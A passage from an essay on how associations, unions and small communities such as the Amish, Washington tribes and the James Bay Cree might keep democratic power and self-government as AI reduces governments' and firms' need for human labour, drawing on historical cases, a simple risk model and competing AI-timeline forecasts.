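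People in chiefdoms with few ruling families are worse off. The quarter of chiefdoms with the fewest ruling families have 1.8 on average, and the quarter with the most have 7.7. Moving from 1.8 families to 7.7 raises literacy by an estimated 7 percentage points and lowers the share of young children with moderate or severe anaemia by an estimated 13 points. The number of families often depended on historical accidents, such as whether a leader had a son. It was also unrelated to the tax the British expected from each area in the 1890s, which suggests that richer places did not start with more families.

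But the same increase in ruling families is associated with less participation in community life. Attendance at community meetings is about 12 percentage points lower, and the share of people who help clear local roads is lower by a similar amount. People are also less likely to belong to savings clubs, work gangs and other groups. A survey that counted only memberships would therefore make civil society look healthiest where chiefs have the fewest rivals.

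Acemoglu and colleagues think these chiefs have captured community life. Villagers need the chief's goodwill to get land, so they come to meetings and try to stay on good terms. The chief uses the meetings to give instructions and make decisions look like the community's will. One chief told the researchers how he influenced national elections: "if I say left they go left".

Villagers might instead be organising to defend themselves against a powerful chief. The researchers reject this because people in these chiefdoms also express more respect for authority. That is reasonable but not conclusive, since people who fear a chief may not tell a stranger what they think. The survey did not observe capture directly, but the researchers use it to explain the pattern and support it with anthropologists' accounts of village meetings. They also cite a study of western India that similarly found worse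 development and more community activity where a landowning elite was dominant.

The same thing could happen to people who depended on a company or ministry for an income from AI. They might attend its residents' forums and praise its managers for fear of losing that income, so high attendance would be a sign of dependence.

### How Georgia used funding and registration laws

Governments can also weaken associations without taking them over. In March 2023, Georgia's ruling party, Georgian Dream, proposed requiring organisations that got more than 20% of their money from abroad to register as agents of foreign influence. Large protests made it withdraw the bill within days. It brought back much the same bill in 2024 and passed it despite even larger protests. In 2025 it passed a new registration law that carried prison sentences, and banned foreign grants that the government had not approved.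 That August, the authorities froze the bank accounts of seven prominent organisations.

Georgians resisted the second attempt at least as strongly as the first, so it probably succeeded because the government was more determined. Their organisations also relied on foreign donors for most of their money, and many had few members who paid dues, a weakness that protests could not fix. Foreign grants had let them criticise the government without fear for their budgets, but the government could threaten nearly all of them at once by changing the law on grants.

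Dues from thousands of members are harder to cut off, but they don't protect an organisation that the state is willing to close. In August 2024, Nicaragua's government cancelled the legal status of 1,500 organisations in one day, hundreds of them churches and other religious groups, and ordered their property seized.

### Which conditions make the difference

Stable democratic government is the most directly tested of the conditions that might explain why strong civil society protects democracy in some cases and not others. But the test, a comparison of German states, covers one country in one crisis, and only 48 of the towns were in stable states outside Prussia.

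Most of the case studies suggest that associations need allies in political parties. Berman points out that German workers and Catholics, whose parties had close ties to their clubs, were less likely to vote for the Nazis, and argues more generally that an active civil society can be dangerous when political institutions are weak. Statistical tests do not support a general rule about parties. In *Civil Society, Party Institutionalization, and Democratic Breakdown in the Interwar Period*, Cornell, Møller and colleagues (2016) found that associations protected interwar democracies whether or not parties were well organised. Bernhard and colleagues also found no sign of the danger Berman describes in their worldwide data. The danger may have been real in Germany, but Germany was probably not typical.

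Satyanath and colleagues found that both clubs anyone could join, such as chess clubs, and exclusive ones, such as gentlemen's clubs, were associated with faster Nazi recruitment. The association looked stronger for exclusive clubs, but the difference could be due to chance. The study therefore gives little support to the idea that clubs with a mixed membership are safer because their members learn to cooperate with people unlike themselves. The case for ties across social groups rests mainly on histories such as that of Solidarity, which succeeded where earlier Polish revolts had failed, partly because workers and intellectuals cooperated.

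None of these studies tests whether independent funding protects an association. The cases of Georgia and Sierra Leone suggest that it matters who can cut off what people need, whether grants or land. A union with its own savings is probably safer than one that relies on a ministry, but nobody has compared large numbers of associations to find out.

The evidence on internal democracy is also indirect. Sierra Leone's chiefdoms do better when more families can compete for power, which suggests that leaders behave better if they can lose their position. But chiefs are local rulers, not officers whom an association's members elect. Elections inside an association can remove a leader who has betrayed its members, but they can't stop members from choosing a dangerous one. Darré's supporters could win posts in the German farmers' league because many members had come to agree with them.

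This research has tested the role of courts even less. South Korea's court was independent enough to remove a president, whereas Georgian organisations could not rely on their courts to protect them from the government. An association can collect evidence and bring a case, but it can't make judges independent.

### What past democracies cannot show about automated ones

All of these studies cover governments that needed people to work, pay taxes and carry out orders. Even the most repressive ones relied on human police. Researchers therefore can't observe whether associations would still protect democracy if governments no longer had these needs.

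A simple model shows why more data of the same kind would not help. Suppose the yearly risk that a democracy breaks down depends on the strength of its associations, C, measured in standard deviations, and on how much the government needs people's work, D:

ln(risk) = a − (b + c × D) × C

The constant a sets the risk when associations are of average strength. The protection in b comes from things like lawsuits and election campaigns, which do not depend on people's work. The protection in c depends on people's work and comes from strikes and officials who refuse orders. If D was about 1 in every past democracy, the 63% fall in risk that Bernhard and colleagues found implies that b + c is about 1, but it does not determine how much of that total is b.

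| Share of the protection that depends on people's work | Fall in risk when D is 1 | Fall in risk when D is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 63% |
| Half | 63% | 39% |
| All | 63% | 0% |

All three rows fit the past equally well but imply very different futures. Even the first row may be too hopeful, because a court ruling or an election result takes effect only if somebody carries it out. In Seoul, parliament had time to vote partly because soldiers hesitated.

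Oil states could provide a partial test. Bernhard and colleagues adjusted for income from oil and minerals, but that adjustment does not show whether associations protect democracy less where such income is high. Even a clear result would apply only to a limited fall in D, because oil states still need soldiers and officials.

German history offers another hint. In March 1920, right-wing politicians and troops seized Berlin in the Kapp Putsch. Unions called a general strike, civil servants refused to cooperate, and the central bank would not hand over money. The coup collapsed within days. In July 1932, the national government removed Prussia's elected ministers by decree, and the unions did not strike. Their reasons included the army's support for the decree and the risk of civil war. Union leaders also doubted that a strike could succeed when more than five million Germans were registered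 as unemployed.

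## Whether communities that limit automation can survive competition

A union, town or country may keep people in charge and still lose influence to rivals that hand everything over to AI. This objection is harder to answer than most because it applies even to networks that bargain well and keep their members involved.

### The argument from competition

The argument has four premises:

1. Keeping people in charge costs something, because they are slower and more expensive than AI.
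2. Rivals that avoid this cost grow faster.
3. The faster-growing rivals can turn their wealth into control over everybody else.
4. No law or treaty reliably stops them.

If all four are true, a community that limits automation must eventually copy its rivals or lose power to them.

Kulveit and colleagues expect this pressure to affect both firms and governments. They warn that if some countries give up the economic benefits of AI to stay answerable to their people, the most powerful economies may be the ones whose people have the least say. They therefore think limits on AI will mostly buy time. But their warning is about which countries would be most powerful, and people in the other countries might still govern themselves.

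*Anarchy as Architect* (Morgan MacInnes, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, *International Studies Quarterly*, 2024) argues more generally that a technology that seems beneficial can make people worse off by giving unequal kinds of state an advantage. Under competition, "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people."

Dafoe, who now works on AI safety and governance at Google DeepMind, explained the reasoning in an interview with 80,000 Hours. A group can live as it likes until it needs resources that others also want or a stronger neighbour threatens it. His main example is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who restricted firearms and most foreign contact for more than 200 years. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships and demonstrated his cannon. Within 15 years the regime had fallen, and the new government began industrialising.

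Historians think Japan kept more of its guns than Dafoe suggests, but it had clearly fallen behind. The sea had protected it, and a country on the Asian mainland would probably have had much less time. Still, the delay lasted two centuries, which is long enough that limits on AI lasting a tenth as long would cover about half of a working life.

Dafoe's other example is Britain's electricity supply, which began as a patchwork of locally controlled systems. He says these survived until the Second World War made their cost excessive. But Parliament ordered a national grid in 1926, so communities can evidently lose much of their control over a technology to ordinary economic pressure, without any military threat.

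Many historians of technology reject this kind of argument. When they look closely at how people adopted a machine, they find individuals making choices, and they worry that talk of inevitability discourages citizens from making different ones. Dafoe replies that local choices can be real even though competition determines which of them last.

### How much ground a slower community loses

Some limits on automation would cost a community a fixed share of its income. Germans, for instance, work about a quarter fewer hours a year than Americans, which makes Germany's output smaller than it could be but doesn't widen that gap every year. Limits that slow growth do much more damage over time. The table shows what happens to a community that starts the same size as its rivals.

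| Rivals' yearly growth | Community's yearly growth | Years until it is half their size | Its size after 20 years, as a share of theirs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2% | 71 | 82% |
| 10% | 3% | 11 | 27% |
| 30% | 3% | 3 | 1% |

The community gets richer in every row. At 3% growth, its income rises by about 80% in 20 years, even in the last row, where it ends up with very little influence. Its people would lose power only relative to others, as long as they could still afford land and energy.

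Countries that use AI probably have only a small lead so far over those that don't, since US output per hour rose only 2.1% in a year. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers what would happen if growth became explosive. Countries might then have to trade safety for growth, which would favour reckless countries and could push societies to hand over functions to AI.

A community can also use AI for most of its work and keep people in charge of the important decisions. This puts it at less of a disadvantage than doing without AI, but the disadvantage could grow as AI improves. If a manager takes a day to approve a plan, that adds little to the total time when the plan took a month to write, but it is nearly all of the total time when the plan took a minute.

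### Whether rivals can turn growth into control

Rich countries don't automatically rule poor ones. Rendall points out that states as varied as Norway, Niger and North Korea manage to survive, but that surviving as a great power is hard. Niger and North Korea show that a country can fall very far behind and keep its independence, though neither is a model to follow. Dafoe accepts that military competition has declined a lot, though politicians can still win support for reforms by warning that a rival is getting ahead.

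The pressure to keep up may also depend on how power is distributed among states. *Technological Change and the International System* examined two centuries of data and found that countries adopted new technologies faster when power was less concentrated. If this pattern holds for AI, smaller countries may face less pressure to adopt it quickly in a world dominated by the United States and China than in one with many equal rivals, although the two leaders would still face strong pressure.

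Advanced AI could make it much easier to turn growth into control. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a state with a decisive lead in superintelligence might replace today's system, in which no government stands above the others, with a hierarchy. It also notes that at most one party could win the race. Most countries that gave up human control to compete would therefore still lose, and their people would also have less power at home. This weakens the case for copying the leaders, at least for countries with no real chance of winning.

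Rivals can also gain control without force, by buying land, funding politicians or supplying technology that others can't do without. Within a single market, they can undercut a slower firm's prices.

A rule that covers the whole market can remove that advantage. The American dockworkers' contract applies from Maine to Texas, so no port it covers can get ahead of another by fully automating. Global rules are much harder to agree on. According to Chatham House, competition between the United States and China has stalled talks on global AI governance, and industry pressure and fear of an American backlash have helped push the European Union to retreat on technology regulation. Small communities have had more success getting exemptions for themselves.

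### How the Amish choose their technology

The Amish are Christians of mostly Swiss and German descent who live mainly in Pennsylvania, Ohio and Indiana. Their church districts usually have 25 to 40 households, few enough to worship in one another's homes. Only men can become ministers, but both men and women nominate candidates, who then draw lots for the post. Twice a year, before communion, the baptised men and women of a district review its rules, called the Ordnung, and say whether they agree with them. If they seriously disagree, the district may postpone communion.

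Often somebody starts using a new device, and ministers and neighbours watch how it affects family and church life before the district accepts it, bans it or sets conditions. Most districts let people ride in cars but not own them. In Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, churches banned telephones from homes around 1910 and later let neighbours share one in an outdoor shed, so people could call a doctor without having a phone interrupt dinner.

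Outside buyers also influence these decisions. In the late 1960s, dairies told Lancaster's Amish farmers to cool their milk in bulk tanks or lose their market. According to the sociologist Donald Kraybill, church leaders accepted the tanks but insisted on diesel engines and batteries instead of mains electricity, and the dairies agreed not to collect milk on Sundays. The farmers could win these terms because the dairies wanted their milk.

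The Amish have grown quickly under these limits. The Young Center at Elizabethtown College estimates that there were about 178,000 Amish in 2000 and 411,000 in 2025, which means their population doubles roughly every 21 years. They have large families, and around 85% of their children join the church as adults. Some of the strictest groups retain the largest share. High retention doesn't prove that everyone who stays is content, since people who leave have had only eight years of school, and a church may shun those who leave after baptism.

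Amish people mostly do without commercial insurance. Neighbours rebuild a barn after a fire, and church funds help with hospital bills. But the Amish use ordinary hospitals, and some of the money comes from auctions where outsiders buy much of what is sold.

The Amish also depend on outsiders for income. Farmland is too expensive for many young families, who have started new settlements or left farming. In one large settlement in northern Indiana, more than half of working-age men had factory jobs in 2007, many of them making recreational vehicles. When sales collapsed in the recession that followed, the Ordnung, the church's rules for daily life, could not protect those jobs. If customers lost their wages to AI, Amish furniture makers would lose business even if they used little or no AI themselves.

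### What the law lets the Amish do

The Amish also need the state's permission to live as they do. In 1961 federal tax officials seized three horses from Valentine Byler, an Amish farmer who refused on religious grounds to pay Social Security tax. Four years later Congress exempted self-employed members of religious groups that look after their own dependants. The Supreme Court refused to extend the exemption to Amish people who work for Amish employers, but Congress did so in 1988.

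In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the Supreme Court ruled that Wisconsin could not make Amish parents send their children to school after eighth grade. The Amish generally avoid lawsuits, so a committee of outsiders, led by a Lutheran minister, organised the defence. The court relied heavily on the community's long religious history and self-sufficiency, and said that a personal or philosophical rejection of modern values, like Henry David Thoreau's, would not have been enough. A secular town that wanted to keep AI out of its schools would therefore find little legal support in the ruling.

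Such exemptions place little burden on the government because so few people use them. The Amish are roughly one in 800 Americans, and as pacifists they threaten no one. If a tenth of the country asked to leave Social Security, Congress would probably refuse.

The Amish show that a community can govern its own technology for generations, even inside a very competitive economy, but they have hardly influenced how anyone else governs theirs. Few of them vote, and they did nothing noticeable to slow the spread of cars or television among their neighbours. At their present rate of growth, they would need about a century to reach 13 million people.

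### Indigenous nations and the return of land

Kulveit and colleagues use Indigenous peoples in North America to illustrate relative disempowerment. They suggest that these cultures are in some ways more vibrant than ever, because artists have modern tools and tribes can use digital media to share knowledge and build ties with each other. Yet these cultures remain marginal within the United States and Canada. Human culture might similarly flourish while AI shapes most of what happens.

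The comparison leaves out how these Indigenous nations lost their influence. Settlers and governments took their land by force and broke treaties with them. Canada banned the potlatch, a ceremonial feast, from 1885 to 1951. Boarding schools in both countries punished children for speaking their own languages, many of which now have few speakers. This history is therefore better evidence of what happens to people who can't enforce their rights than of how communities decline peacefully by losing a competition for audiences.

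It also includes cases in which people regained real power. In the 1850s, tribes in what is now Washington State gave up most of their land but kept the right to fish in their usual places "in common with" settlers. A century later the state was arresting them for fishing there, and they caught only about 5% of the salmon. From 1964 they held "fish-ins", where people fished openly and accepted arrest. The federal government sued the state on their behalf, and in 1974 Judge George Boldt ruled that the treaties entitled them to up to half of the harvestable fish. The Supreme Court largely upheld this in 1979.

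The tribes now manage the fishery jointly with the state. They have also used the treaties to win a ruling that requires Washington to replace hundreds of road culverts that block salmon, at a cost of billions of dollars. The ruling stood after the Supreme Court split 4–4 in 2018. The tribes have had far more influence over the surrounding society than the Amish have. But salmon numbers have fallen, and half of a small catch may not support many families.

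The James Bay Cree in northern Quebec gained influence over energy projects. When the province began building dams there in the early 1970s without consulting them, they went to court and won an order to stop work. A higher court suspended the order within a week, but the case helped produce a 1975 treaty that gave the Cree money, hunting rights and more control over local services. Around 1990 they campaigned against another project, Great Whale, in New York, which had agreed to buy the power. New York cancelled its main contract in 1992, and Quebec shelved the project two years later. Cheaper energy and lower demand also contributed. In 2002 the Cree accepted a different river diversion as part of a deal worth about C$3.5 billion over 50 years.

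Both groups had something that other people needed permission to use, and neither depended mainly on selling its labour. That makes treaty and land rights more promising than the power to strike in an automated economy. But few other communities have treaties, and a government that doesn't need its citizens could ignore the ones that exist.

### Federation and protection by the state

Small communities can join forces without giving up their own rules. *Anarchist Automation* (2026) draws on the political thinker Johannes Althusius, who in the early 17th century described society as a set of nested associations. Families, guilds, cities and provinces would each handle what they could and pass only the rest upwards. The Amish do a little of this. Their districts have no central authority, but since the 1960s a national committee has dealt with the federal government on matters such as conscription.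 Twenty tribes in western Washington share a fisheries commission that provides scientific and policy advice.

Federations are good at sharing experts and lawyers, but they find it harder to compete with a rival that can give orders. Spruyt (1994), in *Institutional selection in international relations*, argues that territorial states gained an advantage over other forms of organisation partly because they could standardise things like weights and measures, which strengthened both their economies and their ability to wage war. The Hanseatic League, a federation of northern European trading towns, was one of those other forms. It had no ruler who could bind every member and held its last general assembly in 1669. The Swiss cantons lasted, but in 1848 they gave a federal government control over customs, currency and foreign policy.

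A federation that limits automation would have the same difficulty. Each member would gain by quietly automating while the others held back, so an enforcement body would have to inspect the members and punish cheating. The stronger that body became, the less control each community would have over its own affairs. AI might make such agreements easier to reach. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that AI diplomats could help rivals make deals that are now too slow or complicated to negotiate.

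A state can protect a community that is too small to protect itself, but it can also withdraw that protection. In 1954 the US Congress voted to end federal recognition of the Menominee, a tribe in Wisconsin with valuable forests and a sawmill. The change took effect in 1961. The tribe's hospital closed, and its leaders began selling land to raise money. Members organised against this, and Congress restored recognition in 1973. They succeeded because they still had an organisation and could find allies in Washington.

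Money from a state creates a further problem. *Statehood Without Capacity* (2026) models governments that have outside recognition but little ability to govern. It predicts that outside transfers reduce the pressure on leaders to build a tax system with their own people, which leaves the government fragile when a shock comes. This is a theoretical result about would-be states, but it bears on places such as Nunavut, the mostly Inuit territory that Canada created in 1999 after a land agreement. Nunavut's people elect their own government, which gets most of its budget from the Canadian federal government.

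Relying on the state therefore doesn't have to defeat the purpose, but it matters what the community relies on it for. Land and treaty rights are harder to take away quietly than an annual payment, and land can also provide income to fight back with. Several of these communities could also turn to a second power. Washington's tribes had the federal government's support against the state government, and the Cree had the support of voters in New York. A community with only one protector is much weaker, and if AI made every government less dependent on people, it might not find a better one.

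### Whether there is time to organise

Most of these gains took years. The table gives rough times for some of the organisations described so far. It includes only successes, so it does not show how many others failed.

| Organisation | Start | Result | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIO, United States | Unions form it, 1935 | US Steel recognises its steelworkers' union, 1937 | 2 |
| Solidarity, Poland | Committee to defend workers, 1976 | Legal independent union, 1980 | 4 |
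| Sub-postmasters' alliance, Britain | First meeting, 2009 | Court victory, 2019 | 10 |
| Mondragon, Spain | Technical college, 1943 | First cooperative business, 1956 | 13 |
| Tribal fishing campaign, Washington | First fish-ins, 1964 | Supreme Court ruling, 1979 | 15 |
| Union federation, Norway | Founding, 1899 | National agreement with employers, 1935 | 36 |

The CIO was fast because it began with existing unions and their money, in the same year that a new federal law protected organising.

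The *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published by the forecasting group AI Futures Project in November 2026, reports that all its contributors now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published the same month, he gave a median date of 2040 for full automation and about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

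If Erdil's median is right, people have about 13 years, enough for the first four results in the table. If the AI Futures Project is right, even the CIO's two years may be too long. The project has just sharply shortened its forecasts, which is a reason both to take the short dates seriously and to avoid planning around any single date.

People will still have some leverage when AI first becomes able to do their work, because firms have to install it and physical jobs may take longer to automate. But their leverage can also start to fall before then. Kulveit and colleagues point out that firms and workers who expect automation will invest less in human skills, which makes automation more likely. An apprentice who doubts that a trade will last also has less reason to join its union.

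AI could speed up the paperwork of organising, but it can't make members' dues fill a strike fund faster or give colleagues ten years of knowing one another. Courts and employers can also take as long as they like. Bloomberg Law found in 2022 that new American unions took an average of 465 days to get a first contract. At that pace, a union recognised on 1 January 2027 would sign in April 2028. Hollywood's writers and actors and the east coast dockworkers already have contracts that run into 2030 and could spend 2027 helping other workers to organise.
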